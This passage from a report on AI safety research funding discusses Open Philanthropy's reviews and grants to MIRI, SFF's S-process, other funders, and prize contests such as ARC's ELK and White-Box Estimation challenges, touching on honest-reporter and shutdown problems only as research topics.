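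MIRI also offered "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which Open Philanthropy left out. In game theory, the grain of truth problem is that a player who learns about an opponent by updating beliefs must start with some belief in the opponent's actual strategy. That is hard to arrange when the opponent is also learning about the player, because each strategy then depends on the other. Soares estimated at least a 40% chance that outsiders would rate this paper "good", higher than for any of the four papers they read. It appeared that year at UAI, an established AI conference.

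Open Philanthropy's reason was that the paper didn't meet other, unnamed criteria. The paper builds on an earlier one that Christiano co-wrote, so the wish to avoid conflicts of interest may have played a part. Soares had counted the two preprints as one of the five results and this paper as another, but the final list has the preprints as separate entries.

These choices matter especially to a hits-based funder. If most of a research group's value lies in its one or two best results, an average over a sample that leaves out the most likely candidates for those results is the wrong statistic. But if Open Philanthropy had let MIRI pick only its most impressive papers, it would have learned less about what a new employee would do with its money.

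### Gregory Lewis's criticism

Gregory Lewis, who had complained more than four years earlier that MIRI had few tangible accomplishments, read the exchange and was unconvinced by MIRI's defence. He argued publicly with Soares that MIRI should have sent the papers academics would rate highest within the funder's constraints, because everyone knew the usual worry about MIRI was the technical quality of its work. He thought it was a surprising error to send unimpressive papers because they had led to something better.

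More broadly, Lewis doubted MIRI's explanation for the cool reception, which was that even experts needed long conversations to understand why the work mattered. He thought it more likely that MIRI was on the wrong track or wasn't doing much good research. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, and the funder had brought in outside experts. Blaming the poor reviews on a lack of understanding, he wrote, made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He also saw little prospect of MIRI building the partnerships it needed with the wider AI community if it couldn't convince someone like Dewey. He did think it was harsh to compare the output to a graduate student's, given how the papers had been selected.

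Soares answered that the selection had been an honest miscommunication. He had given Beckstead what MIRI considered its most important results of 2015, including the clash between the two preprints. When Beckstead proposed to send the papers out for review, Soares gave "Asymptotic Convergence" an 8% chance of a good rating. He meant that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability, whoever read them. He believed Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that the outside reviews would be poor evidence and that the advisors' reviews would still count. Each side then surprised the other. He said that if he had been trying to impress academics, he would have replaced the two preprints with the grain of truth paper and a paper by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs.

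Soares also took the blame for much of the trouble with Dewey. Dewey kept asking which failure an AI system would suffer if its designers didn't understand logical uncertainty, and Soares tried to answer when he should have said at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote up what he had learned, and Soares saw for the first time that Dewey had misunderstood many of MIRI's ideas.

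Lewis makes a good point about the burden of proof. If a research group explains every poor review by the reviewers' lack of context, no review can count against it, and a funder shouldn't accept that for long. But Soares was right that the review's design was unsuited to some of MIRI's work. He pointed out that the proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week, and he saw the achievement as noticing that the two kinds of reasoning conflicted. Reviewers can easily judge how hard a proof was, but not how hard it was to think of the question.

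The two positions also differ on how a strong reviewer should judge MIRI's best result. If the 2016 papers were unrepresentative, the reviewer should rate it more highly than those papers, but if MIRI's research was simply weak, the result should disappoint too. Lewis made an even-odds bet of $1,000 with Carl Shulman that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable. He lost, and at Shulman's request the money went to MIRI.

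### Reviews since 2016

The next review was much smaller. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, generally regarded in the field as outstanding, had assessed logical induction very positively. The funder had never found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The review was the main reason for a larger grant that year. Open Philanthropy did not publish the review or the reviewer's name.

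This supports Soares's complaint about the sample, but only on technical quality. On balance, the advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical about the value of the research, but it had become more confident that MIRI had a "nontrivial chance" of producing something extremely valuable. A funder that looks for hits can reasonably give more weight to one excellent judge's enthusiasm than to the average opinion, and Karnofsky had written that he would worry if no experienced person shared his view.

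How much one enthusiastic review should count depends, though, on how many people the funder asked. If each qualified expert has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre result, a funder that asks ten of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one who does. Open Philanthropy doesn't report how many researchers it asked about logical induction or how it obtained this review.

In 2017, Dewey published an essay giving his own reasons for doubting highly reliable agent design, which filled part of the gap on the grant page. The essay is an argument by one member of the funder's staff, not a panel's assessment. No funder is known to have since published a review of a whole alignment agenda as deep as the 2016 one, which included named results, written questions, several outside experts and the researchers' own forecasts. A less prominent example may exist, and funders may well have commissioned reviews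 that they kept private.

The time and effort required are one likely reason. The review took time from Dewey and the reviewers, and so much from MIRI that Open Philanthropy counted it among the reasons for making the grant. It estimated that MIRI's staff had spent several times as much effort as charities usually do when GiveWell pays them to take part in an evaluation. For a small group, that takes time away from the research under review. Publishing the results may also lead other donors to give less if the verdict is mixed. Soares worried about this in the autumn of 2016, when MIRI's fundraiser had brought in about $384,000 with four days left, perhaps 35 to 60% of what he would have expected based on earlier years. He didn't know whether the review was to blame, and some donors may have assumed that Open Philanthropy would now cover MIRI's costs.

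## How funders decide whether to renew a grant

Unlike a reviewer, a funder can stop paying a research group. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI covered one year, so the funder soon had to decide how the mixed reviews of 2016 should affect future funding. It recommended three more general-support grants by 2020, bringing the total for all four to about $14.6 million. Outsiders can compare the conditions it set at the start with the reasons it gave for each grant.

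### Four grants to MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but decided against it because of doubts about agent foundations. Staff still thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 because it would best signal their attitude, and because it was close to what they expected to offer strong, but not the very strongest, academic groups in the field.

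Much of Open Philanthropy's case for giving MIRI any money had little to do with its theorems. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work describing the problem of giving AI the right values, which it had written about in depth by 2001. Open Philanthropy also wanted a wider range of approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with helping other useful researchers and organisations get started.

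The funder saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after one year, partly so that MIRI could plan ahead. After two years, it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth. To renew again, it expected to need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case that agent foundations was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or new benefits of some other kind. Elsewhere on the same page it was stricter, saying it was unlikely to keep renewing for more than two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

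| Grant | Amount | Length | Main published grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Doubts about the research, outweighed by uncertainty and other benefits |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive review; less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Pros and cons much as before; a committee set the amount |

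Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2017, sooner than it had expected, and gave MIRI two and a half times as much per year. The main reason was the very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally offer a comparable grant to any lab because of one such review, but that this one strengthened an existing case based on MIRI's thoughtfulness, shared values and unusual perspective. A second reason, unrelated to anything MIRI had done in the meantime, was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement.

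It is debatable whether the 2017 grant met the conditions. The review assessed the quality of one result, while the first condition was about relevance, and most of the advisors' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. A sympathetic reader could say that a more robust case for a small chance of enormous value is a stronger case. But the grant did not have to meet the conditions, because it was made after one year and Open Philanthropy had set them for the decision after two.

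The deeper reassessment would have been due in 2018. Open Philanthropy made its next grant in February 2019, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) explains it in one sentence. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and a committee's aggregated judgements set the amount. It used nearly the same sentence in 2020 for a grant almost three times as large. On neither page did it mention a reassessment, MIRI's work on machine learning or the conditions from 2016.

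MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the remainder of its 2019 grant would provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. This was almost three times the annual sum Open Philanthropy had decided against giving in 2016 because it had doubts about the research.

The renewals may have been justified, since Open Philanthropy's staff may have learned a lot from private conversations with MIRI. But the explanations became shorter as the grants grew. Outsiders can't tell which condition MIRI met or whether anyone checked, which a sentence or two on the 2019 page would have made clear.

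The conditions were also easy to satisfy. "New positive impact along some other dimension" could cover a successful workshop or one talented recruit. Researchers can't tell from such a condition what they have to achieve, and the funder can hardly use it to justify stopping.

### From one officer to a committee

Open Philanthropy usually had one programme officer investigate a group and recommend a grant, which senior decision-makers then approved or rejected. This makes one person responsible, and the officer can learn the subject well enough to ask hard questions. But a lot depends on that officer's taste, especially if the group relies on the grant for half its income.

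By 2019, Open Philanthropy was experimenting with a committee of staff and trusted outside advisers to set grants for several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how members read material from each organisation, met to discuss it, and then individually divided a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later. The average of their allocations determined the grants.

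Suppose five members would give a group $0, $0, $1 million, $1 million and $8 million. The average is $2 million, although four of the five would have given it $1 million or less. Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority or consensus decisions so that one member's strong opinion could still have some effect.

Averaging makes it harder to give reasons, though. In this example, nobody on the committee thinks $2 million is the right amount, so nobody can argue for it. Each of the five members could write down their reasons, but Open Philanthropy published only the result for MIRI. This may be why the pages for 2019 and 2020 contain so little argument.

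Open Philanthropy said it set up the committee because it had particular difficulty understanding each grantee well enough to provide proper oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It also thought that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations were deeper than they were. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy had done so might have been relying on scrutiny that Open Philanthropy considered insufficient.

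It ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its staff teams.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a more elaborate procedure for combining opinions. According to SFF, Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it and named it the S-process, for "simulation", because an app simulates how the money would be divided.

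SFF asks a group of recommenders to read the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a marginal utility curve, which shows how much good the next dollar would do. In one version of the app, the recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent in between. Simulated copies of the recommenders then took turns giving out $1,000 at a time. Each copy gave to the applicant where its recommender thought the next dollar would do the most good, taking into account what the others had already given.

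Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each and are considering two applicants, a theory group and a training programme. The curves are straight lines that fall to zero.

| | Theory group: value of first dollar | Theory group: no use beyond | Training programme: value of first dollar | Training programme: no use beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | $100,000 | 8 | $400,000 |
| Ben | 0 | – | 6 | $300,000 |

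Ben gives all his money to the training programme. Ana starts with the theory group, but the value she places on each further dollar there falls quickly. Once she and Ben have each spent $25,000, she values another dollar at 7.5 for either applicant, and from then on she divides her money to keep the two values equal. The theory group ends up with $50,000 and the training programme with $150,000, and Ana values the next dollar at 5 for both.

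The committee's method of averaging would have given the theory group half as much. If each divided the whole $200,000 alone, Ana would give the group $50,000 and Ben would give it nothing, which averages to $25,000. In the S-process, Ana gets exactly the division she wanted, because Ben's money pays for most of what she would have given to the training programme.

The example also reveals a weakness, because applicants have a reason to plan for growth. Suppose the theory group persuades Ana that it could use $200,000 instead of $100,000. She values its first dollar no more than before, but its grant rises from $50,000 to about $86,000. The group may have good uses for the extra money, but an applicant that asks only for what it needs can expect to receive less. Recommenders could also manipulate the result. If Ana and Ben both liked the training programme, each would be tempted to understate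 its value and let the other pay for it.

The funder has his own curves, which represent how much money he wants each recommender to direct. He can also adjust the final amounts and make other grants outside the process.

### What the S-process gave to theorists

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.33 million in total. Twelve recommenders took part: six in a Main Track, three in a track on fairness and three in a track on freedom. The app also averaged everyone's curves to create an artificial recommender.

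MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000, with $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. The Fairness Track and the artificial average recommender gave it nothing. The three people on the Freedom Track therefore accounted for 97% of the recommendation. The year before, MIRI's recommendation was $54,000, all from the Freedom Track.

In its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) said it generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders could publicly disown a grant they thought was bad. Only one grant on the 2024 list is marked this way, and two recommenders had objected to it.

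The S-process therefore suits agent foundations, where most experts are doubtful and a few are enthusiastic. In 2025 it recommended about $1.2 million for four recipients who work on agent foundations or closely related theory: the Eisenstat Research Program, John Wentworth, the Agent Foundations Field Network and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. But the process also raises the risk of funding a mediocre group, because only one of the twelve recommenders has to overrate it.

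Matching pledges provide a partial check. Of MIRI's $1,607,000, Tallinn would pay $1,392,000 only if other donors gave too, and the rest had already gone out as an advance. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025, partly to make organisations less dependent on one source. They also require a group with one passionate supporter to convince someone else before it gets the full amount. But small donors may know less about the mathematics than the recommenders do, so the pledges test a group's fundraising ability more than its research.

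SFF doesn't renew grants in the usual sense. A group applies again in a later round and may face different judges. SFF named entirely different Main Track recommenders in 2024 and 2025, though some in each year stayed anonymous. Between the two rounds, the recommendation for the training programme MATS fell from $639,000 to $289,000, while the total for all applicants rose by about 80%. MATS may have needed less from Tallinn, the new judges may have had different priorities, or they may have thought less of its work. The published tables list amounts but not reasons, though recommenders can publish their own inputs.

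The curves can also guide other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how the same recommenders would have divided another $15 million. MIRI would have received $160,000, while METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, would have received $1.21 million. MIRI was apparently already close to the amount its supporters thought useful. An average or a programme officer's recommendation wouldn't reveal this, because neither shows where the next dollar should go.

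For 2026, Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a Main Track of $10 million to $20 million with six recommenders.

### Other funders in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, relies mostly on its own staff, who investigate grants and write them up. Junior people do some of this work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows who would help lead grant investigations with a mentor. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* asked researchers for a short expression of interest and listed what the funder was looking for in each research area. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, put the planned spending at roughly $40 million, with more available if the applications were good enough.

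Criteria for each research area make a funder more predictable. Applicants can see whether their work fits, and reviewers can compare similar proposals. But a programme like ELK, whose question changed as ARC learned more, may fit the criteria one year and not the next without getting worse.

The Long-Term Future Fund gives much smaller amounts, often to individuals. It gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020 and planned to publish its reasons for that round of grants within weeks. It has since made hundreds of grants in just over a year, and explaining each one carefully in public would take much of its managers' time.

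The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, looks more like an ordinary research council. The institute checks whether applicants are eligible, then judges their expressions of interest against preset criteria. Under the 2025 timetable in the institute's *The Alignment Project*, shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their full applications with a "Research Sponsor", and the institute would then decide within three to five weeks. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute can also provide computing resources and a researcher to discuss ideas with during the project.

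A researcher who talks to the team regularly could be more useful for a renewal decision than any final report because, like a good ARPA programme director, they can judge the team's work as well as its results. But the same person may have helped design the project and be reluctant to admit that it was a bad idea.

Sixty projects in eight countries received the first grants in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The fund had about £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports over 800 applications, so about one in thirteen succeeded. The original timetable allowed a week between the deadline and the first results, which would be very little time to read 800 proposals about mathematics,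 learning theory and economics.

The institute brought in many more outsiders for another programme, on protecting society and critical infrastructure from AI risks. The UK AI Security Institute says more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, and an expert panel then helped select 20 for grants of up to £200,000. Panels like this work well for choosing proposals in established fields, but in agent foundations, Open Philanthropy had struggled to find even one suitable outside reviewer for the theorem-proving paper.

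Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is closer to the ARPA model. In its Safeguarded AI programme, a programme director sets a technical goal and funds teams to work on parts of it.

Except for ARIA's, these procedures are mainly for choosing proposals. Renewing a grant means judging its results, and new funds have few results to judge. Griffin expected a second round of the Alignment Project in the summer of 2026, only months after the first grants. Any team that reapplied then could have offered a better proposal but few results.

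### Looking back at the Future of Life Institute's grants

Open Philanthropy published one detailed retrospective on an early AI safety grant. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, ran the field's first formal grant competition, mostly with money from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 teams applied. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than the competition could otherwise fund. The competition funded 37 projects, and the winners had to report to FLI once a year. Open Philanthropy planned to follow their publications and talks, but didn't expect to be able to judge confidently how well the projects were succeeding.

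Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) appeared a year and a half into the projects. About eight of them had fallen below the funding line before Open Philanthropy contributed. Based on the first-year reports, staff thought that six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

The success rate of six out of eight comes from a tiny sample. If the eight projects were drawn at random from a large set of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 35% to 97%. The grantees also wrote the reports themselves. Open Philanthropy had already seen how self-reporting can distort a funder's view. FLI's early summary had led it to expect noticeably more very strong proposals than it found when it read them. Open Philanthropy attributed this to FLI being both a partner that should share bad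 news and an organisation seeking money.

Open Philanthropy was more tentative about the competition as a whole. Daniel Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly, and they probably wouldn't have happened without a grant. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway. He had low confidence in these opinions because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but Open Philanthropy thought its own money had probably made only a small difference to those totals.

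One lesson it drew was to worry more about drift, in which a proposal nominally addresses AI safety but the researchers in practice continue work they would have done anyway. Counting papers can't detect this, because such a project may produce more papers than an honest attempt at a new problem. Someone has to read the papers and check whether they address the question in the proposal.

Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to spare them unjustified damage to their reputations. As a result, outsiders can't check whether it was right to call two projects disappointing and six successful.

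Sempere's 2021 review of the Long-Term Future Fund found that 11 of 23 grants met or exceeded expectations. Without the 6 grants he could find little about, the share is 11 of 17, or 65%, close to the 75% for FLI's marginal projects. The similarity probably means very little, because both reviews measured results against expectations, and a funder with low expectations will score well.

SFF's published tables also show both a quick judgement and a slower one. Applicants can ask for an advance, called a speculation grant, before the recommenders finish their work. If the recommenders later suggest less than the advance, the applicant keeps the difference. In 2024 this excess came to $0.85 million, about 18% of the speculation grants in that round. More than half of it went to one laboratory at the Australian National University, which had received a $480,000 advance but a final recommendation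 of only $32,000. The later judgement isn't necessarily better, since the recommenders may have had different priorities.

### Reasons for stopping

Funders announce new grants far more readily than they explain why old ones ended. Nobody seems to have counted how often funders of AI safety research do explain, and the available cases provide little evidence. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave up its plan to publish in-depth reviews of its grants.

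Closing a whole programme is harder to do quietly. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced on the page for its request for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. It gave no reason in the notice.

When a funder stops supporting a single group, often the only public sign is that the group is missing from the funder's list of grants. SFF recommended $197,000 for ARC in 2024, but ARC is not on its published list for 2025. ARC may not have applied, it may have had enough money from other sources, or the recommenders may have turned it down. Another donor would interpret each of these very differently, but can't tell from SFF's list which one happened.

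Funders have decent reasons not to explain a refusal publicly. In a small field, an explanation could make it hard for a researcher to find another funder or a job, and the funder may be wrong about the work. It could also draw the funder into an argument it has little to gain from. But these reasons don't apply to totals. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants in technical AI safety in 2025, so it could report how many groups asked for a renewal, how many it refused, and how many refusals were because of the quality of the research, without identifying any group.

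## Prize contests for open alignment problems

A funder that runs a contest announces a problem and a sum of money, lets anyone try, and pays after seeing the results. It therefore has no renewals to decide and does not pay for failed attempts. Unlike most grants, which go to people the funder has investigated, a prize can go to a student nobody in the field has heard of.

Someone who spends a month on a losing entry in a prize contest gets nothing, so most people will enter only if they have the time to spare or already have an idea. Manso's model also suggests that a contest lasting a few weeks favours ideas people already had over long exploration, because it has no second period in which entrants could benefit from a failed first attempt.

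Contests also differ in how they pick winners. ARC has tried both judging entries itself and scoring them with a computer program. A sponsor that judges entries itself can reward a promising idea that doesn't work yet, but entrants depend on its taste. Anyone can check a program's score, but the sponsor has to find a task whose answer a program can measure.

### The ELK contest

In January 2022, soon after publishing its report on ELK, ARC invited outsiders to act as builders in its builder-breaker game. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, they had until 15 February to propose a way of training an honest reporter. A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK, as long as it survived every counterexample ARC had already published.

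ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that cleared this bar, and $50,000 for one that it hadn't considered before and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. Promising ideas that ARC already knew, new counterexamples and useful clarifications could earn an amount in between. ARC made the final decisions itself and admitted that the rules weren't fully precise. Entrants could email an outline, and ARC would tell them whether they were on the right track if it had time.

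The published counterexamples can be summarized as nine features of a world in which existing approaches fail. Entrants had to handle all nine or argue that some were impossible.

Two natural proposals show how the list worked. The first penalises complicated reporters during training, in the hope that translating the model's knowledge is simpler than imitating a person. Both kinds of reporter fit the training answers, so the penalty determines which one training produces. ARC's counterexample is a model whose picture of the vault is vastly larger than a human's and built from different concepts. The honest translator then needs an enormous mapping between the two sets of concepts, while the human simulator needs only the smaller human picture, so training produces the simulator. The second proposal penalises computing time instead. But the translator may have to consult a large part of the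 model to answer one question about the diamond, while imitating a person still takes little computation.

Other features of the scenario ruled out catching the thief later. For example, the thief might replace the camera's feed with a simulation so convincing that nothing anyone did afterwards would reveal the theft.

The list of counterexamples could also grow during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample, which later entrants also had to address. ARC had already added counterexamples for four earlier proposals and given their inventors $11,000 in retroactive prizes.

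The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals, and 8 of them shared $70,000. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. ARC would have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the essay on hits-based giving, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000. About 28% of the proposals received an award.

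### What ARC got for the money

ARC's ELK contest cost about $1,400 per proposal. Its total cost was a little over half of the one-year grant Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in 2016. The contest produced no solution, and the unclaimed $50,000 prize is weak evidence that ELK is hard, since entrants had only a few weeks and many were new to the problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that a major purpose of the contest was to support people while they learned enough about the problem to contribute, and it deliberately paid for ideas it already had. The contest did well by that standard, since its 32 full prizes suggest that a fair number of people reached that point. One unsuccessful entrant commented on ARC's list of first-round winners that they had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends but had learned some basics of modern machine learning.

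The contest's clearest benefit was a researcher, Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone in the first round and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. He later joined ARC, co-wrote its 2026 paper on random networks and helped organise its next contest. He might have joined without the prize, but a small theory group could reasonably value one such colleague more than any of the proposals.

There is less evidence that the entries changed ARC's agenda. Later in 2022 ARC turned from training reporters to the presumption of independence, which it called central to its approach to ELK. The failure of so many training strategies may have encouraged the move. But ARC had doubted from the start that better training data would be enough, and had told entrants that they probably needed to look inside the model.

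The contest also raised the question of who deserves credit for an idea. David Dalrymple, who had received a $5,000 retroactive prize, thought he would have been half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the credit by Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first, because his comment alone wasn't the proposal, and raises the chance of the idea from 1/2 to 1 if he comes second. The average is 1/4, so Dalrymple suggested that ARC move 25% of his prize to Viteri, and he believed that it had. A sponsor that sees only the finished entry can't do this calculation, so it depends on winners to disclose who helped them.

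### The AI Alignment Prize and the AI Alignment Awards

In November 2017, Paul Christiano, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev opened an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, for work on alignment in general. *From Announcement* reports that the first round drew over 40 entries by the end of December. This was much more than the organizers had hoped for, so they gave six winners $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000 and started another round at once.

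Interest then fell. In the comments on *Announcement*, the post naming the winners of the fourth round, one reader estimated that about 30 fewer people had entered than in the first. This reader suspected that beginners had given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were, and had felt similarly discouraged in the second round. Others blamed fading novelty. One commenter thought that AI safety camps, where newcomers work together on research projects, had been a much better use of money. These are only impressions. A prize for recent work may also use up the ideas people already had.

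The AI Alignment Awards set narrower problems and offered up to $100,000. One contest was about goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent that always found a coin at the end of a game level during training may learn to run to the end even when the coin is somewhere else. The other contest was about the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people turn it off. Open Philanthropy supported the shutdown contest with $75,000 over a year and a half.

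The AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honorary mentions of $1,000.

| Contest | Entries | Entries that earned money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | Over 40 | 6 | Under 15% |
| ELK contest | 197 | 56 | 28% |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 12 | 10% |

The shares say little about quality, because ARC set out to pay many people and the other organisers didn't.

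One machine learning researcher criticised the choice of judges for the Awards because the judge with the most conventional credentials was an early-stage PhD student, which would suggest to outsiders that no senior person took the subject seriously. The organisers said they hadn't designed the contests to attract established researchers. They agreed that precise criteria and a more diverse panel were better, other things being equal, but thought the core problems of alignment were still too poorly defined for precise criteria. That is a fair reason to rely on judgement, but it makes the choice of judges more important, since entrants have no precise criteria to appeal to.

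A contest may also pose the wrong problem. Below the results announced in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023), Ryan Carey pointed readers to a paper he was about to present at the UAI conference. The shutdown contest built on MIRI's idea of corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The paper argues that corrigibility is not quite what a safety guarantee needs, and proposes "shutdown instructability" instead. An entrant who solved the contest problem perfectly might therefore still have fallen short of a safety guarantee.

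### A contest with a computed score

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest that depends much less on judgement. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets the task of estimating a network's average output, the same task as in ARC's paper on random networks. A contestant's program may analyse the weights, run the network on samples, or do both.

AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, scores each program on many networks. No formula gives the true average, so it uses a very large number of sample runs as the reference. For each network,

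score = MSE × max(f, C/B)

where MSE is the mean squared error, C is the computation the program used, B is the budget, and f is a floor, set at 0.5 on the contest's main page. A lower score is better. The floor stops a very cheap and inaccurate program from winning, and a program that exceeds the budget gets the score it would have got by guessing zero everywhere.

A program that runs the network N times and averages the outputs has error V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs, and uses cN compute, where c is the compute per run. When its total compute is between the floor and the budget B, its score is (V/N) × (cN/B) = Vc/B. This doesn't depend on N, so taking more samples doesn't help. To improve the score, a contestant has to make the samples less variable, use less compute per run, or use a method other than sampling.

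A contestant could also try to memorise the test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to a submission that used the same amount of computation on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones. He or she asked whether this was allowed, and AIcrowd replied that it would decide the prizes only by running each team's chosen programs on freshly generated networks.

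| Round | Units per layer | Hidden layers | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $100,000 |

ARC set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves its understanding of the problem. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leave this award to ARC's discretion rather than basing it only on the score. ARC prefers "mechanistic" methods and is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable AI-written code. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC planned to review about the top ten submissions for this prize. Winners of any prize must release their code under an open-source licence.

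### What the contestants found

In the warm-up for the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the best programs seem to have been variants of ARC's own method, cumulant propagation, with learned corrections. ARC's method copes badly with depth, so ARC then made the network four times deeper in the hope of new ideas. The best programs in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling instead, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). AIcrowd was still running the private re-evaluation of Phase 1 when it opened Phase 2, so these findings come from the public leaderboard and from what contestants chose to publish.

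In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published methods with help from an AI system. The survey covers contestants' own claims, which nobody has refereed, but its main findings agree with what the organisers reported. In one team's measurements, the benefit of the more elaborate version of ARC's method fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32.

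Several of the strongest published programs ran the network on 66,048 carefully spread inputs instead of random ones. One contestant gave a computer-checked proof that, in an idealised version of the problem, no other fixed set of that size or smaller could do more than about 0.02% better by the proof's measure. If the proof is right, it is more useful than another small gain on the leaderboard, because other contestants can stop looking for a better set of this kind.

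Team Puffi made the advance most relevant to ARC. The team changed how cumulant propagation compresses its statistics from layer to layer, which cut the error in the last layer by 77% compared with ARC's version. Its method still had about eight times the error of the best sampling method on the same networks.

ARC had strongly expected that the best programs would avoid sampling entirely. The Phase 1 results are evidence against this for networks of this shape, but not against ARC's theorem, which concerns networks that are very wide for their depth. ARC made the network wider and shallower for Phase 2, and said it did so to make methods like its own more competitive. The organisers said at the town hall that they expected cumulant propagation to win in the long run, and that exploring sampling methods was less interesting as research.

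ARC openly gave its reason for changing the network, so the change isn't drift. It is also sensible to study a method where it has a chance of working. But because the change was meant to help one approach, a win for that approach is weaker evidence that it is generally better. If ARC's methods win Phase 2, funders should consider that result together with the Phase 1 result.

### Duplication and secrecy

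In a contest, many people may try the same thing without knowing it. If 197 proposals each contained a different idea with a 1% chance of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86%. If the proposals were all variations on 20 ideas, the chance would be only 18%. ARC posted common ideas with a counterexample to each, which gave later ELK entrants a way to avoid some repetition.

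A contest with a leaderboard gives contestants a reason to hide what works until the contest ends. By the middle of August 2026, four teams had separately built the same kind of input set for the White-Box challenge. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 scored submissions beat his own, and that almost none of those 864 were documented. jamesrahenry wrote that "score prizes reward silence", while prizes for contributions reward publishing.

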